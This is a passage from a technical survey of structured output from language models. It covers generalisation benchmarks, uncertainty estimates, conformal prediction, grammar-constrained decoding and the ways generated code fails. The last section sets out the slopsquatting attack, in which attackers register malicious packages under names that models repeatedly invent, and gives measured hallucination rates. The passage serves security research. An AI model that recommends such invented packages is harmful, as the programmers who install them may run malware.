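The rules apply at any depth, so the parser does not have to learn to handle depth from examples. However, Wei chose the 26 types to suit COGS and SLOG, and another task would need new ones.

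In *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules* (2026), Wei let a network learn the combining rules, and accuracy was 67.3%. The failures were unusually regular. In one category, the system scored 41.4% on 1,000 questions that fell into ten grammatical patterns. It got every question right in six of the patterns and every question wrong in the other four. It could handle "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", where the verb keeps its object, but not questions that ask about the object. Nobody seems to have checked whether large language models also get entire patterns right or wrong. If they do, an average score is weak evidence of whether a model can handle a particular structure.

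Some specialised systems now achieve near-perfect scores on SCAN. *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (2025) reports 99.6% for a model trained on randomly generated grammars, but the model must be given the grammar of the new task. *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025) notes that methods with near-perfect scores need either extra training data or drastic architectural changes that nobody has shown to work beyond such benchmarks.

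It is harder to establish how well the largest models handle new combinations, because SCAN and COGS have been public for years and outsiders cannot check which combinations were in a commercial model's training data. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) avoided this difficulty by using freshly generated problems. It found that the models of early 2025, including o1, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed easy but tedious tasks once the problems were large enough. Those models are now several generations old, and no comparable results seem to be available for the leading models of late 2026.

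### Outputs longer than any in training

Length generalisation is the ability to handle sequences longer than those in training. Models may fail at this because they stop too early, since every training output ended by a certain point. Lake and Baroni tested this explanation by preventing their networks from stopping before the correct length. The best network's accuracy on long SCAN outputs rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so early stopping was a large part of the problem. But even with this constraint, accuracy fell from 96% for outputs of 24 actions to 23% for outputs of 48.

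According to *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), model size and the number of training examples often do not determine whether a transformer generalises to longer inputs, and success varies from task to task. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) summarises a conjecture that transformers can generalise to longer inputs on tasks that a simple RASP program can solve. RASP is a small programming language modelled on the operations of a transformer.

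Theorists have begun to work out how long the training examples must be. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that some simple transformers generalise to longer sequences once the training sequences are long enough for the model's behaviour on them to simulate its behaviour on longer ones. More complex tasks need longer examples. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, find that lengthening the training examples can be exponentially more efficient than adding more of them.

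Long training can even reduce performance. In *Length Generalization Needs Proper Regularization* (2026), performance on inputs longer than those in training peaked after 12,000 to 28,000 steps and then declined, as though the model had overfitted to the training length. Without weight decay, a standard method against overfitting, the peak came at 44,000 steps and was 55% higher on a benchmark of long inputs, but the score later fell by almost half. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, substantially reduced the problem. These tests lengthened the input, so the results may not fully apply to long outputs.

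Another approach avoids long sequences. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) has a model reason in segments and start each one from a summary of the last. In Sudoku experiments, the segments stayed about as long as in training, while the total length of the reasoning varied by orders of magnitude. The paper acknowledges that this is much easier than true length generalisation. The approach also works only if a short summary can hold everything the next segment needs.

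### Knowing when to distrust an output

If a model cannot avoid these failures, it would help to know when one is likely. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, distinguish uncertainty about one token from uncertainty about the whole sequence. Token-level uncertainty is the entropy of the next token's distribution, given the prefix. Sequence-level uncertainty is the entropy over complete outputs,

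H = −Σ_y p(y | x) log p(y | x)

Practitioners estimate H from samples or from the outputs in a beam, and usually divide by length so that long outputs do not automatically look more uncertain.

Sequence-level entropy counts different wordings as different answers. Suppose a model answers a question about a building with "1979", "In 1979", "It was 1979" or "The year was 1979", each with a probability of 25%. Its sequence-level entropy is 2 bits, although all four answers give the same year. A second model that answers "1979" half the time and "1997" half the time has an entropy of only 1 bit, so it looks more reliable by this measure even though its answers disagree about the year.

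Malinin and Gales reduce this problem by training several copies of a model from different random starting points. The entropy of their averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual models leaves the knowledge uncertainty, which measures how much the models disagree:

knowledge uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model)

If all the copies spread their probability over the same four wordings in the same way, the two terms are equal and the knowledge uncertainty is zero. If half the copies always output "1979" and the other half always output "1997", the knowledge uncertainty is 1 bit.

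The distinction matters most for unfamiliar inputs. Malinin and Gales used ten English–German translation models to measure how often an unfamiliar input had higher uncertainty than a familiar one. Guessing would score 50%. For knowledge uncertainty, they used a variant that is easier to estimate from a beam.

| Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts of spoken English | 74.1% | 75.0% |
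| English with the words shuffled | 82.7% | 96.5% |
| German | 34.9% | 89.2% |
| French | 21.7% | 79.6% |

When the input was French or already in German, the models copied it into the output with high confidence. Total uncertainty was therefore lower than on ordinary English, and using it to detect these inputs would have been worse than chance. The models still disagreed with each other enough for knowledge uncertainty to detect most cases, but this required training and running ten models.

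Total uncertainty worked better for finding errors on a mixture of easy and hard inputs. On a scale where 0 is useless and 100 is perfect, it scored 66 to 72 at detecting badly transcribed speech and 39 to 46 for bad translations. Some of that gap comes from the scoring, because good translations also get low BLEU scores when they are worded differently from the reference. In speech, where each word is either right or wrong, the models could also flag single words. A low probability for the chosen word predicted errors slightly better than high entropy at that position.

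### Sets of outputs with a guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%, whereas an uncertainty score does not give an error rate. For structured outputs, this set could hold thousands of programs or translations, too many for anyone to read. The method in *Conformal Structured Prediction* (Zhang, Li and Bastani, 2024) instead returns a short description of the set: a few ranges of years, a number whose last digits are unknown, or a program with holes in it.

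For a given threshold τ, the method finds the smallest set of outputs that has a total model probability of at least τ and can be described with at most m pieces, such as m ranges of years. It chooses τ using held-out examples with known answers. It starts with a high τ, which gives large sets, and lowers it step by step, counting how many sets miss the right answer at each value. When there are too many misses, it stops and keeps the previous value.

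To guarantee 90% coverage with 99% confidence from 100 held-out examples, the method accepts at most three misses. If the true miss rate were above 10%, the chance of seeing three or fewer would be below 1%. Lowering τ further after a threshold fails this test would not be safe, because the sets for different thresholds may not be nested, and a later threshold could pass by luck.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answer is a year between 1970 and 2020, using a Llama model that was right only about a third of the time. One question was when 7 Lincoln Square was completed. The correct answer is 1979. At 90% coverage, the method returned 1979, 1997, 2007 and 2015–2019 when it could use four ranges, and 1979–2019 when it could use one. At 80% coverage with four ranges, it returned only years from 1997 onwards and missed the answer, which is consistent with a guarantee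 that permits one miss in five.

The guarantee depends on the new questions coming from the same distribution as the held-out ones. *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) states a slightly weaker condition for conformal prediction in general, exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples carries no information. Distribution shift violates both conditions. The three misses in 100 were evidence about the old distribution, and a threshold chosen on medical text can have any miss rate on subtitles. An overconfident model makes this worse, because it reaches τ with fewer outputs and so returns smaller sets when they should be larger. A new kind of answer can make the method fail completely. If a building was finished in 1965, no threshold helps, because every set contains only years from 1970 to 2020.

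## Forcing outputs to obey a grammar (from 2021)

An uncertainty score can indicate that an output is unreliable, but a program that reads JSON also needs every record to have the right form. Roth and Yih's solver needed a score for every label in advance, which an autoregressive model can't supply. Constrained decoding instead enforces the rules during generation by blocking, at each step, any token that would make a valid output impossible.

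### Masking tokens

The rules usually take the form of a grammar, which defines the set of valid outputs. The decoder repeats four steps:

1. A parser reads the prefix and works out what the grammar allows next.
2. The decoder treats a token as legal if at least one valid output begins with the prefix followed by that token.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
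4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again, and picks a token.

The end marker is legal only when the output is complete. For a legal token, the new probability is

q(token | prefix) = p(token | prefix) / α(prefix)

where p is the model's own probability and α is the sum of p over all legal tokens.

Suppose a model must output a JSON record that indicates whether two directors share a nationality. The first token must be an opening brace, so masking gives the brace a probability of 1 even if the model gave it 0.04 and gave "The" a higher probability. The only legal values for the nationality field are "true" and "false". If the model gives them 0.3 and 0.5, with 0.2 on other tokens, their sum α is 0.8, and masking rescales them to 0.375 and 0.625.

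### From database queries to JSON

Models fine-tuned to write database queries in SQL often produced invalid ones. *PICARD* (Scholak, Schucher and Bahdanau, 2021) parsed each query as the model wrote it and rejected any token that would make the query invalid. On two sets of questions about databases, this raised T5 models from passable to state-of-the-art performance.

Checking tens of thousands of tokens at every step is slow, so later engines do much of the work in advance. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how one of them, Outlines, compiles the rules into an automaton. For a flat pattern such as a date, the automaton has a fixed number of states, and the engine can store a list of legal tokens for each. Nested brackets also require a stack that records which ones are still open, and the number of possible stacks is unlimited, so the engine can't store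 a list for each one.

Tokens also don't correspond one-to-one with the symbols of a grammar. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) give the example of a single token containing both the opening parenthesis of a function call and the brace after it. Such details are easy to get wrong. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025), which introduced a simpler engine, found that other tools often crashed or produced incorrect outputs.

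*XGrammar* (2024) introduced an engine that vLLM and SGLang, two programs for running language models, now use for structured output. OpenAI added structured outputs to its API in August 2024, and Anthropic offers them too. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) proves that, for any given token, a finite automaton can recognise all the parser stacks on which that token is legal. An engine can therefore run an automaton over the stack and look up a precomputed mask. For JSON, Java, Go and Python, this makes constrained decoding nearly as fast as ordinary decoding.

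Speed also depends on how the grammar is written. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that two grammars for the same set of outputs always give the same masks but can require very different amounts of work. For strings of the letters a and b, a grammar that adds one letter at a time needs constant work per token. With a grammar that builds strings by joining any two shorter ones, an engine that tracks every possible parse needs work per token that grows with the square of the length.

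### Valid if it ends

Masking guarantees form but not content, so it would not stop the self-contradictory record about the two film directors.

Masking also does not guarantee that the output ends. Alpay and Senturk prove only that every output that reaches its end marker is valid. JSON allows any number of spaces and line breaks between its elements. Suppose the model's most probable continuation is a sentence of explanation, but the grammar allows only a comma, a closing bracket or whitespace. If whitespace is the most probable of the three, greedy decoding adds a space, and the next step presents nearly the same choice. This can continue until the model reaches its token limit. Every prefix is valid, but the result is an unfinished record that no program can read.

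A grammar that limits whitespace prevents this particular loop, but lists, strings and numbers can also go on indefinitely. Li, Rahili and Zhao discuss a pattern that accepts one or more digits and so never forces the number to end. They extend the pattern to include the symbol that must follow the number, such as a closing parenthesis. The model can then end the number by writing that symbol, but the pattern still doesn't force it to.

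In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) used XGrammar to make four small models answer mathematics questions in JSON. Between 2% and 9% of the outputs still did not match the schema, probably because they were unfinished.

### Legal tokens that lead to dead ends

Masking also changes which valid outputs a model produces. Özgü and colleagues illustrate this with a grammar that allows only 00000 or a 1 followed by any four bits. Suppose a model gives every five-bit string the same probability, 1/32. Seventeen are valid, so if their relative probabilities stay the same, each should have a probability of 1/17, or about 6%.

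Both 0 and 1 are legal as the first bit, so masking leaves each with a probability of 1/2. After a 0, only another 0 is legal, so the decoder always completes 00000. That string therefore has a probability of 1/2, and each of the other sixteen has 1/32. This happens for the same reason as label bias, because each step passes on all its probability even if the path later proves unlikely.

The same thing happens when models write code. In *AdapTrack*, Li, Li and Li (2025) asked a model for the function that computes a matrix's rank in version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine learning library. Without masking, the model gave a probability of 57% to `matrix_rank`, which that version no longer has, 19% to the correct `linalg.matrix_rank`, and only 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else. With masking, `matrix_power` rose to 58% and the correct function to 20%. The mask allowed the token "matrix"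 because some existing functions start with it, and the model chose that token 60% of the time. After `matrix_`, the model put 99.6% of the probability on "rank". The mask removed "rank", and nearly all of its probability went to "power".

### The ideal correction

The distribution to aim for is the model's own, restricted to valid outputs and rescaled. By Bayes' rule, its probability for the next token is

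p(token | prefix, valid output) = p(token | prefix) × g(prefix, token) / g(prefix)

Here g is the probability that the model would produce a valid output if it continued from that point without constraints. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) calls this expected future grammaticality.

In the five-bit example, g is 1/16 after a first 0, because four more zeros must follow, and 1 after a first 1. Multiplying each by 1/2 gives 1/32 and 16/32. Rescaling these gives a first 0 the correct probability, 1/17.

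Masking in effect sets g to 1 for every legal token. If all the legal tokens have the same g, this causes no distortion, because rescaling cancels the shared factor. Differences in g cause distortion, which Alpay and Senturk bound in terms of how widely g varies among the legal tokens.

Computing g exactly means adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations. The number of continuations usually grows exponentially with length, and dynamic programming can't shorten the sum because a language model's probabilities depend on the whole prefix. Rejection sampling avoids the sum by generating complete outputs freely and discarding invalid ones. This gives exactly the right distribution, but if one output in 10,000 is valid, each valid output takes 10,000 attempts on average.

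### Feasible mass

Reddy and colleagues call the total probability of the legal tokens the feasible mass, α. At each step, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the masked distribution from the model's own is exactly log(1/α), which is about 0.1 when α = 0.9 and 4.6 when α = 0.01. The divergence for complete outputs is the expected sum of the per-step divergences.

Feasible mass also explains the 1/2 in the five-bit example. Under masking, a valid output's probability is its original probability divided by the product of the α values at every step. For 00000, α is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at each of the other four, so its probability is (1/32) / (1/2)^4 = 1/2. For the other valid strings, α is always 1, so their probabilities stay at 1/32.

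Masking causes only part of this divergence. Any method that returns only valid outputs must diverge from the model's distribution by at least log(1/P), where P is the probability that an unconstrained output is valid. In the example, the minimum is 0.63 and masking diverges by 1.39. If every valid record must start with a brace that has a probability of 0.01, forcing the brace adds 4.6 to the divergence but doesn't change the records' relative probabilities. Even the ideal correction can give poor answers, because it preserves the relative probabilities of JSON records, and the model's reasoning may be worse in JSON than in ordinary text.

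### Drafting before constraining

Reddy and colleagues address both problems by first having the model answer without constraints, then adding this draft to the prompt and using constrained decoding to write the final record. The draft makes the record's tokens much more probable. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the average feasible mass rose from 0.46 to 0.82.

In one example, the task was to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 for x, and the record had a single field for the answer. Masking alone gave 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, while drafting first gave the correct answer, 14.

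The table shows how often answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were both correct and valid. The record had a list of steps before the answer, so the model could reason there even without a draft.

| Model size | Masking alone | Draft, then masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 15.2% | 39.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 49.4% | 73.9% |
| 7 billion | 81.6% | 91.3% |
| 14 billion | 86.4% | 95.2% |

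Extra tokens don't fully explain the gain. On MATH500, a harder set, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 6.4% with masking alone and 15.8% with a draft when each method had 900 tokens in total. With 600 tokens each, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved only from 14.0% to 17.4% with a draft.

The second stage rarely repairs a wrong draft. On MATH500, it turned at most 3.3% of wrong drafts into right answers, while 16% to 27% of correct drafts ended in a wrong or invalid record. Feasible mass is also a weak guide to correctness. When Reddy and colleagues used it to choose among five drafts, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 35.2%, compared with 39.4% by majority vote.

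### Estimating, backtracking and retraining

Other methods try to approximate g. ASAp, an algorithm from 2024, starts with an estimate of 1 for every prefix it hasn't explored. When it finds an illegal token, it lowers its estimates for all the prefixes that lead there. In the five-bit example, the first output is still 00000 half the time. After generating 00000, ASAp has found that 1 is illegal after each of the zeros, so its estimate for a first 0 falls to 1/16 and all later outputs have the right probabilities.

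*Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains the drawback of ASAp: it has to discover each error before it can avoid it, and the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with length. Generating one output with a full SQL grammar took Özgü and colleagues about 84 minutes.

ASAp uses what it learns only for later outputs, whereas AdapTrack can also revise the current output. Once `matrix_rank` is found to be illegal, the corrected probability of starting with "matrix" falls from 60.46% to 0.55%. AdapTrack therefore keeps that token with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9%, and otherwise goes back and chooses another. The proof that this preserves the model's relative probabilities covers only the outputs explored during decoding.

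Li, Li and Li tested AdapTrack on 419 TensorFlow library functions that have longer names in version 2. The prompt did not state the version, but the program that checked for legal tokens used the correct list of names. With version 2 names, DeepSeek Coder (6.7 billion parameters) found the right function 6.0% of the time without constraints, 11.0% with masking and 50.6% with AdapTrack. The test was designed to expose the problem, so the gain on ordinary code should be smaller. On 1,000 GitHub files that used these functions, Qwen2.5 Coder improved from 35.6% with masking to 49.3% with AdapTrack.

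SHIM, the method of Özgü and colleagues, learns g in advance. They sample 1,000 outputs from the model without enforcing the grammar, label every token by whether its output turned out valid, and train a small model to predict that label. The small model's inputs are the candidate token and the state of the parser, including any half-finished symbol. During decoding, SHIM multiplies each legal token's probability by the predicted g. If none of the 1,000 outputs is valid, SHIM has no valid examples to learn from, so it suits grammars that the original model already follows fairly often.

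*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) retrains the language model itself by reinforcement learning, without labelled answers. The model generates several valid outputs for each input, and a frozen copy of the original model scores them. One part of the reward measures how probable the output is given the input. The other measures how well the copy can reconstruct the input from the output, which discourages generic answers. Both parts are necessary. With reconstruction alone, the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 at finding names in text fell from 75.2% to 59.7%.

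The table compares each method with plain masking. The tests differ, so only the two rows on divergence are directly comparable. Divergence here is the distance from the model's own distribution over valid outputs, so lower is better.

| Method | Measure | Masking | With the method | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAp | Divergence, 14 grammars | 0.16 | 0.35 | 5.6 times as long per output |
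| SHIM | Divergence, 14 grammars | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1,000 outputs and up to 5 minutes of fitting per grammar |
| AdapTrack | Correct TensorFlow functions | 11.0% | 50.6% | About 60% more model calls |
| GrammarRL | Mean BLEU or F1, three tasks | 52.8 | 62.6 | Retraining for each grammar |
| Draft first | Correct and valid, four benchmarks | 32.9% | 43.5% | 13% to 46% more time |

ASAp did worse than masking partly because Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 outputs per grammar, before its estimates had settled. They did not measure whether SHIM's outputs were more often correct. GrammarRL needs no extra computation per output once trained, but it does not always beat search. At finding names, the retrained model scored 78.7% with greedy decoding, while the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7% with beam search.

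AdapTrack and SHIM help when the model assigns high probability to a good valid output but masking makes decoding miss it. If the model ranks valid outputs poorly, a draft or retraining is more promising.

### Types and scopes in programs

An ordinary grammar can't require a program to define a variable before using it, because that depends on the rest of the program. Li, Rahili and Zhao therefore track which variables exist at each point and their types, and build small grammars from this information. Where a function needs a string, the decoder allows only text in quotation marks, string variables and expressions that produce strings. They used this method to generate game mechanics for a video game in sLua, a simplified and strictly typed version of Lua. With further restrictions on the language, they can also guarantee that the scripts run without errors and eventually stop.

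Mündler and colleagues developed a similar method for TypeScript in 2025. Li, Li and Li tested it with four models on two sets of programming problems. With up to three sampled attempts per problem, type constraints raised the share of problems solved in all eight combinations of model and problem set. With a single greedy attempt, the constraints lowered that share in five of the eight, by up to 4.6 percentage points.

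The losses with greedy decoding point to a fault in the checker. Every token in a correct greedy program should be legal, so masking should leave the program unchanged. The checker must therefore have rejected some valid programs or failed to finish in time. Even a perfect checker could not verify that a well-typed program does what the user asked, which requires tests.

### Whether required formats reduce accuracy

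Tam and colleagues reported in *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) that format restrictions made models worse at reasoning. Reddy and colleagues cite that paper and two later works for losses of 10% to 30%. Replies blamed the prompts and how the researchers extracted answers from the text. JSONSchemaBench, a 2025 benchmark built from about 10,000 real schemas, found small gains from constrained decoding, even on GSM8K.

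Reddy and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the prompt from that of masking. The table shows their results on MATH500. The first three score columns show the percentage of correct answers. The last comes from their main comparison, in which the prompt asks for JSON, no masking is applied, and an invalid record counts as wrong.

| Model size | Plain prompt | Prompt describes the schema | Same prompt with masking | Prompt only, record must be valid |
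|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 6.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 30.0 |
| 7 billion | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 40.4 |
| 8 billion | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 27.0 |
| 14 billion | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 47.0 |

Describing the schema lowered scores by at most 5.2 points, and masking lowered them by another 9 to 28. Reddy and colleagues conclude that masking causes most of the loss. But the last two columns are nearly the same for every model, so for a user who needs a valid record, masking did almost no worse here than asking for one in the prompt. Much of the apparent loss comes from counting only usable records on one side of the comparison and correct answers in any form on the other.

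Notation may explain why the two columns match, though nobody seems to have tested this. MATH500 uses LaTeX, in which a square root is `\sqrt`, but JSON doesn't allow a single backslash before an s. A model that doesn't double the backslash writes an invalid record, unless masking forces it to continue with a character other than s, much as it had to continue `matrix_` with "power".

On other tasks, the effect of masking depends on how well the model follows the format unaided. On FOLIO, which requires formulas in a strict logical notation, at most 1% of outputs were both correct and valid with prompts alone, compared with 15% to 23% with masking. On GSM8K, masking lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 91.1% with a prompt alone to 86.4%, but raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 76.8% to 80.9%. The smaller model's improvement is consistent with the gains in JSONSchemaBench.

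Letting a model reason before it writes structured output doesn't always prevent the loss in accuracy. A 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 63.2% on MATH500 when it answered freely, but 51.2% when masking began only after its reasoning. The score was 62.6% when a second model of the same size converted the first model's draft into JSON, though the second model may simply have been better at writing JSON.

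These models date from 2024 and early 2025 and have at most 14 billion parameters. A stronger model that almost always writes valid JSON unaided has a feasible mass close to 1 at nearly every step, so masking can change little. It could still do worse by answering without first working through the problem, because a record with a single answer field has no room for the reasoning.

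## Generated code (from 2021)

A syntactically valid program can still crash, compute the wrong result or contain a security vulnerability, and a single wrong token can be enough to cause any of these. A wrong word in a translation usually leaves the rest readable, but a program with `<=` in place of `<` may read past the end of a list and crash, even if every other line is correct.

Distant parts of a program must also be consistent. If a function takes two arguments, every call to it, in any file, must supply two of the right types in the right order. Repairs can therefore interfere with each other. In *CodeWalk* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fixed every bug when each appeared alone, but scored 78.6% when several of the same bugs shared a file. If the repairs had been independent, the score would have stayed at 100%.

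Most tasks also have many correct solutions. Two correct sorting functions may not have a line in common, so comparing a program with a reference answer says little, and researchers run it on tests instead. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test. If c of n samples pass, the estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 3 samples out of 10 pass, pass@1 is 30% and pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%.

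### Kinds of failure

Suppose the task is to write a Python function that looks up a film's ratings in a database, stores them in a list `r` and reports the average.

| Failure | Example | What can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | `sum(r) / len(r` lacks a closing parenthesis | A parser |
| Types | `"Average: " + 4.2` adds text to a number | A type checker, or running the line |
| Call to something that doesn't exist | `r.mean()`, although Python lists have no `mean` | A type checker, or running the line |
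| Wrong behaviour | `sum(r) / (len(r) - 1)` divides by the wrong number | A test with a known answer |
| Insecure behaviour | `"WHERE film = '" + name + "'"` lets a user type database commands into the name | A security test or a careful reviewer |

Masking can prevent the first kind of failure, and type-constrained decoding prevents the second and part of the third, but neither can prevent the last two.

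### Completing code that contains a mistake

In 2021, OpenAI's paper on Codex, an early language model for code, reported that the model wrote worse programs when the code in its prompt had subtle bugs than when that code was correct. The gap remained when the prompt asked for correct code, and it grew with model size. A plausible explanation is that a model trained to continue text learns to match the text's quality, and a better model matches it more closely.

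*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (Dinh, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect on unfinished programs. Whether an unfinished program has a bug depends on how it ends, so the paper defines a potential bug as a small edit to a correct prefix that makes a previously correct completion fail. One task is to determine whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The correct prefix adds each transaction to the balance, and the altered one subtracts it. A model could still finish the altered program correctly by checking whether the balance ever rises above zero, but it would have to detect the change.

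They made 1,896 such prefixes by reversing an operator in solutions to HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems. They took a second set of prefixes from real submissions to programming contests. The table shows pass@1 for CodeGen, a model with 2 billion parameters.

| What the model received | Reversed operator | Real submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct prefix | 54.9% | 37.8% |
| Prefix with a potential bug | 3.1% | 4.3% |
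| Prefix removed | 9.3% | 8.6% |
| Suspicious line rewritten, then completed | 24.9% | 7.2% |
| Completed, then repaired by another model | 23.6% | 4.7% |

The fall from 54.9% to 9.3% comes from losing a useful partial solution. The bug causes the further fall to 3.1%, since the model would have done better with no prefix. Some of that harm may be unavoidable because the model could not change the prefix. The repair model helped much less with real submissions because it was designed for mistakes such as wrong operators.

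### Whether newer models still copy mistakes

Newer models can usually rewrite the code they receive, but they often leave its mistakes in place. *Coding in a Bubble?* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on code that was correct by itself but wrong for the program it had to join. In one example, a function combined two status flags with `+`, but the surrounding program needed a bitwise "or". GPT-4o kept the `+` and gave it a probability of 100%. It chose the right operator when the researchers replaced the `+` with a blank or with a minus sign, which looked wrong even without the context.

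Across 3,683 such bugs, the models' pass rates were on average 23% lower in relative terms than when the same places were blank. Kimi-K2, for example, fell from 70.8% to 55.8%. In nearly 60% of the failures annotators examined, the model had copied the bug. The copied tokens had an average probability of 0.98, so a warning based on low token probability would have missed most of them. Each of the four models also did worst, relative to the others, on the bugs it had generated itself. If the rankings were random, the chance of this would be (1/4)⁴, or 0.4%.

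Stoica, Rebedea and Mihaescu (2026), in *Large Language Models for Programming*, asked OpenAI models either to fix people's failed contest submissions or to solve the same problems from scratch. Averaged over 356 submissions, GPT-5-nano solved 90% from scratch and 76% by fixing, and GPT-5.1 solved 96% from scratch and 89% by fixing. Fixing did slightly better only for GPT-5.1 on submissions that needed a tiny change (95% against 93%). The test favours starting from scratch because the repair prompt included an instruction to change as few lines as possible, and because the models may have seen solutions to these public problems in training.

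The most recent evidence concerns coding agents, which explore a project's files, edit them and run commands. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed code from real C and C++ projects where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred, then asked agents to write the missing code. They used two versions of each project, one in which similar code elsewhere contained the necessary safety checks, such as making sure that an index lies within an array, and one in which it lacked them.

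For the same task, the share of secure implementations was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the insecure version. All five models did worse there, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In a second experiment, agents wrote a new web application in a folder next to unrelated ones. When those were insecure, the share of correct and secure applications was only 3.4 points lower than when there were none, perhaps because the agents had little reason to consult them. Telling the agents to be careful about security reduced the effect but did not remove it.

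When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code instead, the agents attributed the flawed choice to following other code in 76.5% of cases. A model's explanation of its own choices is weak evidence of what caused them, but here it agrees with the controlled comparison.

Good examples do not always help. In *SoK* (2025), models that saw the corrected version of a function reproduced vulnerabilities at least as often as models that saw the vulnerable version. Patterns learned in training may be part of the reason. *Model See, Model Do?* (2026) found that code models generated known bugs more often than their fixes, even though the training data contained more fixes than bugs overall. This tendency was strongest for bugs whose fix was absent from the data.

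Leading models still copy mistakes, but they do not show the collapse that Dinh and colleagues measured. GPT-5.1 lost 7 points when it started from buggy code, while CodeGen lost 52, although CodeGen could not edit the code it started from.

### Rewording the prompt

A prompt can affect the generated code even when the prompt contains no mistakes. *ReCode* (2022) tested this with more than 30 kinds of change that should leave a task's meaning intact, such as rewording the description, renaming a function or reformatting the code. It counts a problem as solved only if the model solves every altered version, much as exact match requires every part to be right. Models of that period were most sensitive to changes in the syntax of the code they had to continue.

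Newer models are sensitive to the form of the answer. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) asked models to fix bugs in human-written programs by returning either the whole program or only the changed lines. Returning only the changed lines lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 67.7% to 62.2% and o4-mini's from 66.1% to 55.1%. Similarly, when Stoica and colleagues replaced their short repair prompt with a longer one that had more rules about keeping the original lines, the models preserved more of the code but usually fixed fewer bugs. The longer prompt changed the instructions as well as the wording, so this is not a pure test of robustness to rewording.

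### Packages that do not exist

Most programs rely on packages, bundles of ready-made code that a programmer installs by name from a public registry. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes generate package names that are in neither registry.

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models and checked whether the packages named in the code were listed on PyPI or npm. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models did not exist. The models invented 205,474 different package names.

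Many of the invented package names recur. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and not once for 39%. As with the empty translation, the error is in the output to which the model assigns the highest probability, so always choosing more probable tokens does not remove the recurring names.

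Attackers can also exploit the recurrence of invented package names, in an attack called slopsquatting. The attacker asks popular models many programming questions, notes which invented names keep appearing, and registers malicious packages under those names. When a model later suggests one of these packages and a programmer installs it, the malicious code runs. Checking that the package exists doesn't prevent this, because the attacker has already registered it.

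Models had often suggested installing `huggingface-cli`, although no package existed under that name. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the security researcher Bar Lanyado registered a harmless package under the name and counted 30,000 downloads in three months. Automated systems may account for some of them.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, repeated the study with the same questions and five models available in April 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages the models named did not exist. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, had a rate of 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models no longer appears among these five. The comparison with 2024 is rough because Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list the packages they needed, while Churilov took package names only from the install commands and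 import statements in the models' answers. The questions had also been public for over a year and may have been in the newer models' training data.

All five models invented the same 104 package names, so one malicious package could reach users of several companies' models. Attackers do not yet seem to exploit this on a large scale. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, at least one with malware. However, at least 23 other names the models suggested had hosted malware that the registries later removed.

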